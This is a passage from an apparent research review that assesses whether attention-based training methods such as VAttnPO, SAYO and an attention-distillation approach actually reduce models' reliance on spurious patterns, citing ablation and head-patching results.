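| Credit shuffled among the tokens | 70.86 |

All three altered versions did slightly or clearly worse than GRPO, so the benefit depends on what the reference contains and on which tokens get the credit. This is good evidence that ordinary regularisation doesn't explain the benefit. But the reference records where the model attends when it has the answer. If the model associates "waterbird" with water, the reference may include the water, and VAttnPO will give extra credit to the tokens that attend to it.

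### Missing tests for spurious patterns

| Method | Random-target control | Planted cue | Reversed test | Measure of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | None | None | None | None |
| OPASD | Partial | None | None | None |
| SAYO | None | None | None | Before training only |
| VAttnPO | Shuffled patches and shuffled credit | None | None | Before training only |

The two measures of reliance are also indirect. On 100 questions, Ou and colleagues reduced an untrained model's attention to the region that contained the answer. Accuracy fell from 14% to 3% when they removed this attention completely. The model needed the region, but they didn't weaken attention to another region for comparison or repeat the test after training.

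Zheng and colleagues blocked access to the generated tokens that had attended most to the reference's main patches. This lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than blocking other tokens at similar positions did. The result shows that the answer depended on those tokens, but doesn't directly show that it depended on the image patches.

These experiments therefore show that attention-based training can improve large models on difficult benchmarks, but not that it makes them rely less on spurious patterns. A developer could easily test this by planting a cue, such as a red border around most training images whose correct option is A and around test images with other answers. Rewards based only on the final answer would probably reinforce use of the border. SAYO's boxes would exclude it, so SAYO has the best chance of passing such a test, provided that rewarding attention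 also changes what the model uses.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) gives reason to doubt that last step. A large teacher writes out its reasoning and assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. Students learn to reproduce the teacher's text, and an added loss trains their attention to match the teacher's at the tokens where it chooses a code. To test whether this changed the computation, Saha Roy copied the outputs of a student's 40 most important heads into its run on another patient's record. In SmolLM3-3B, a student from a different model family, the copied outputs restored 77% of the original preference between similar codes after training with the attention loss, compared with 48% after training on the text alone at the same numerical precision. After training with attention targets at random positions, they restored 30%, less than the 42% before any training.

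The teacher's targets therefore changed which heads the decision depended on, and their content mattered. Yet Saha Roy detected no improvement in the accuracy of the codes. In 260 of 264 hospital records, students trained with the targets also attended more to the evidence that human coders had marked. But deleting that evidence weakened their preference for a code's first letter only slightly more than it did for students trained only on the text. The difference was 0.3% of the preference on those records and 1.4% on Spanish case reports. A separate test with altered evidence in 33 cases also found no sign that the students' decisions had become more responsive to it.
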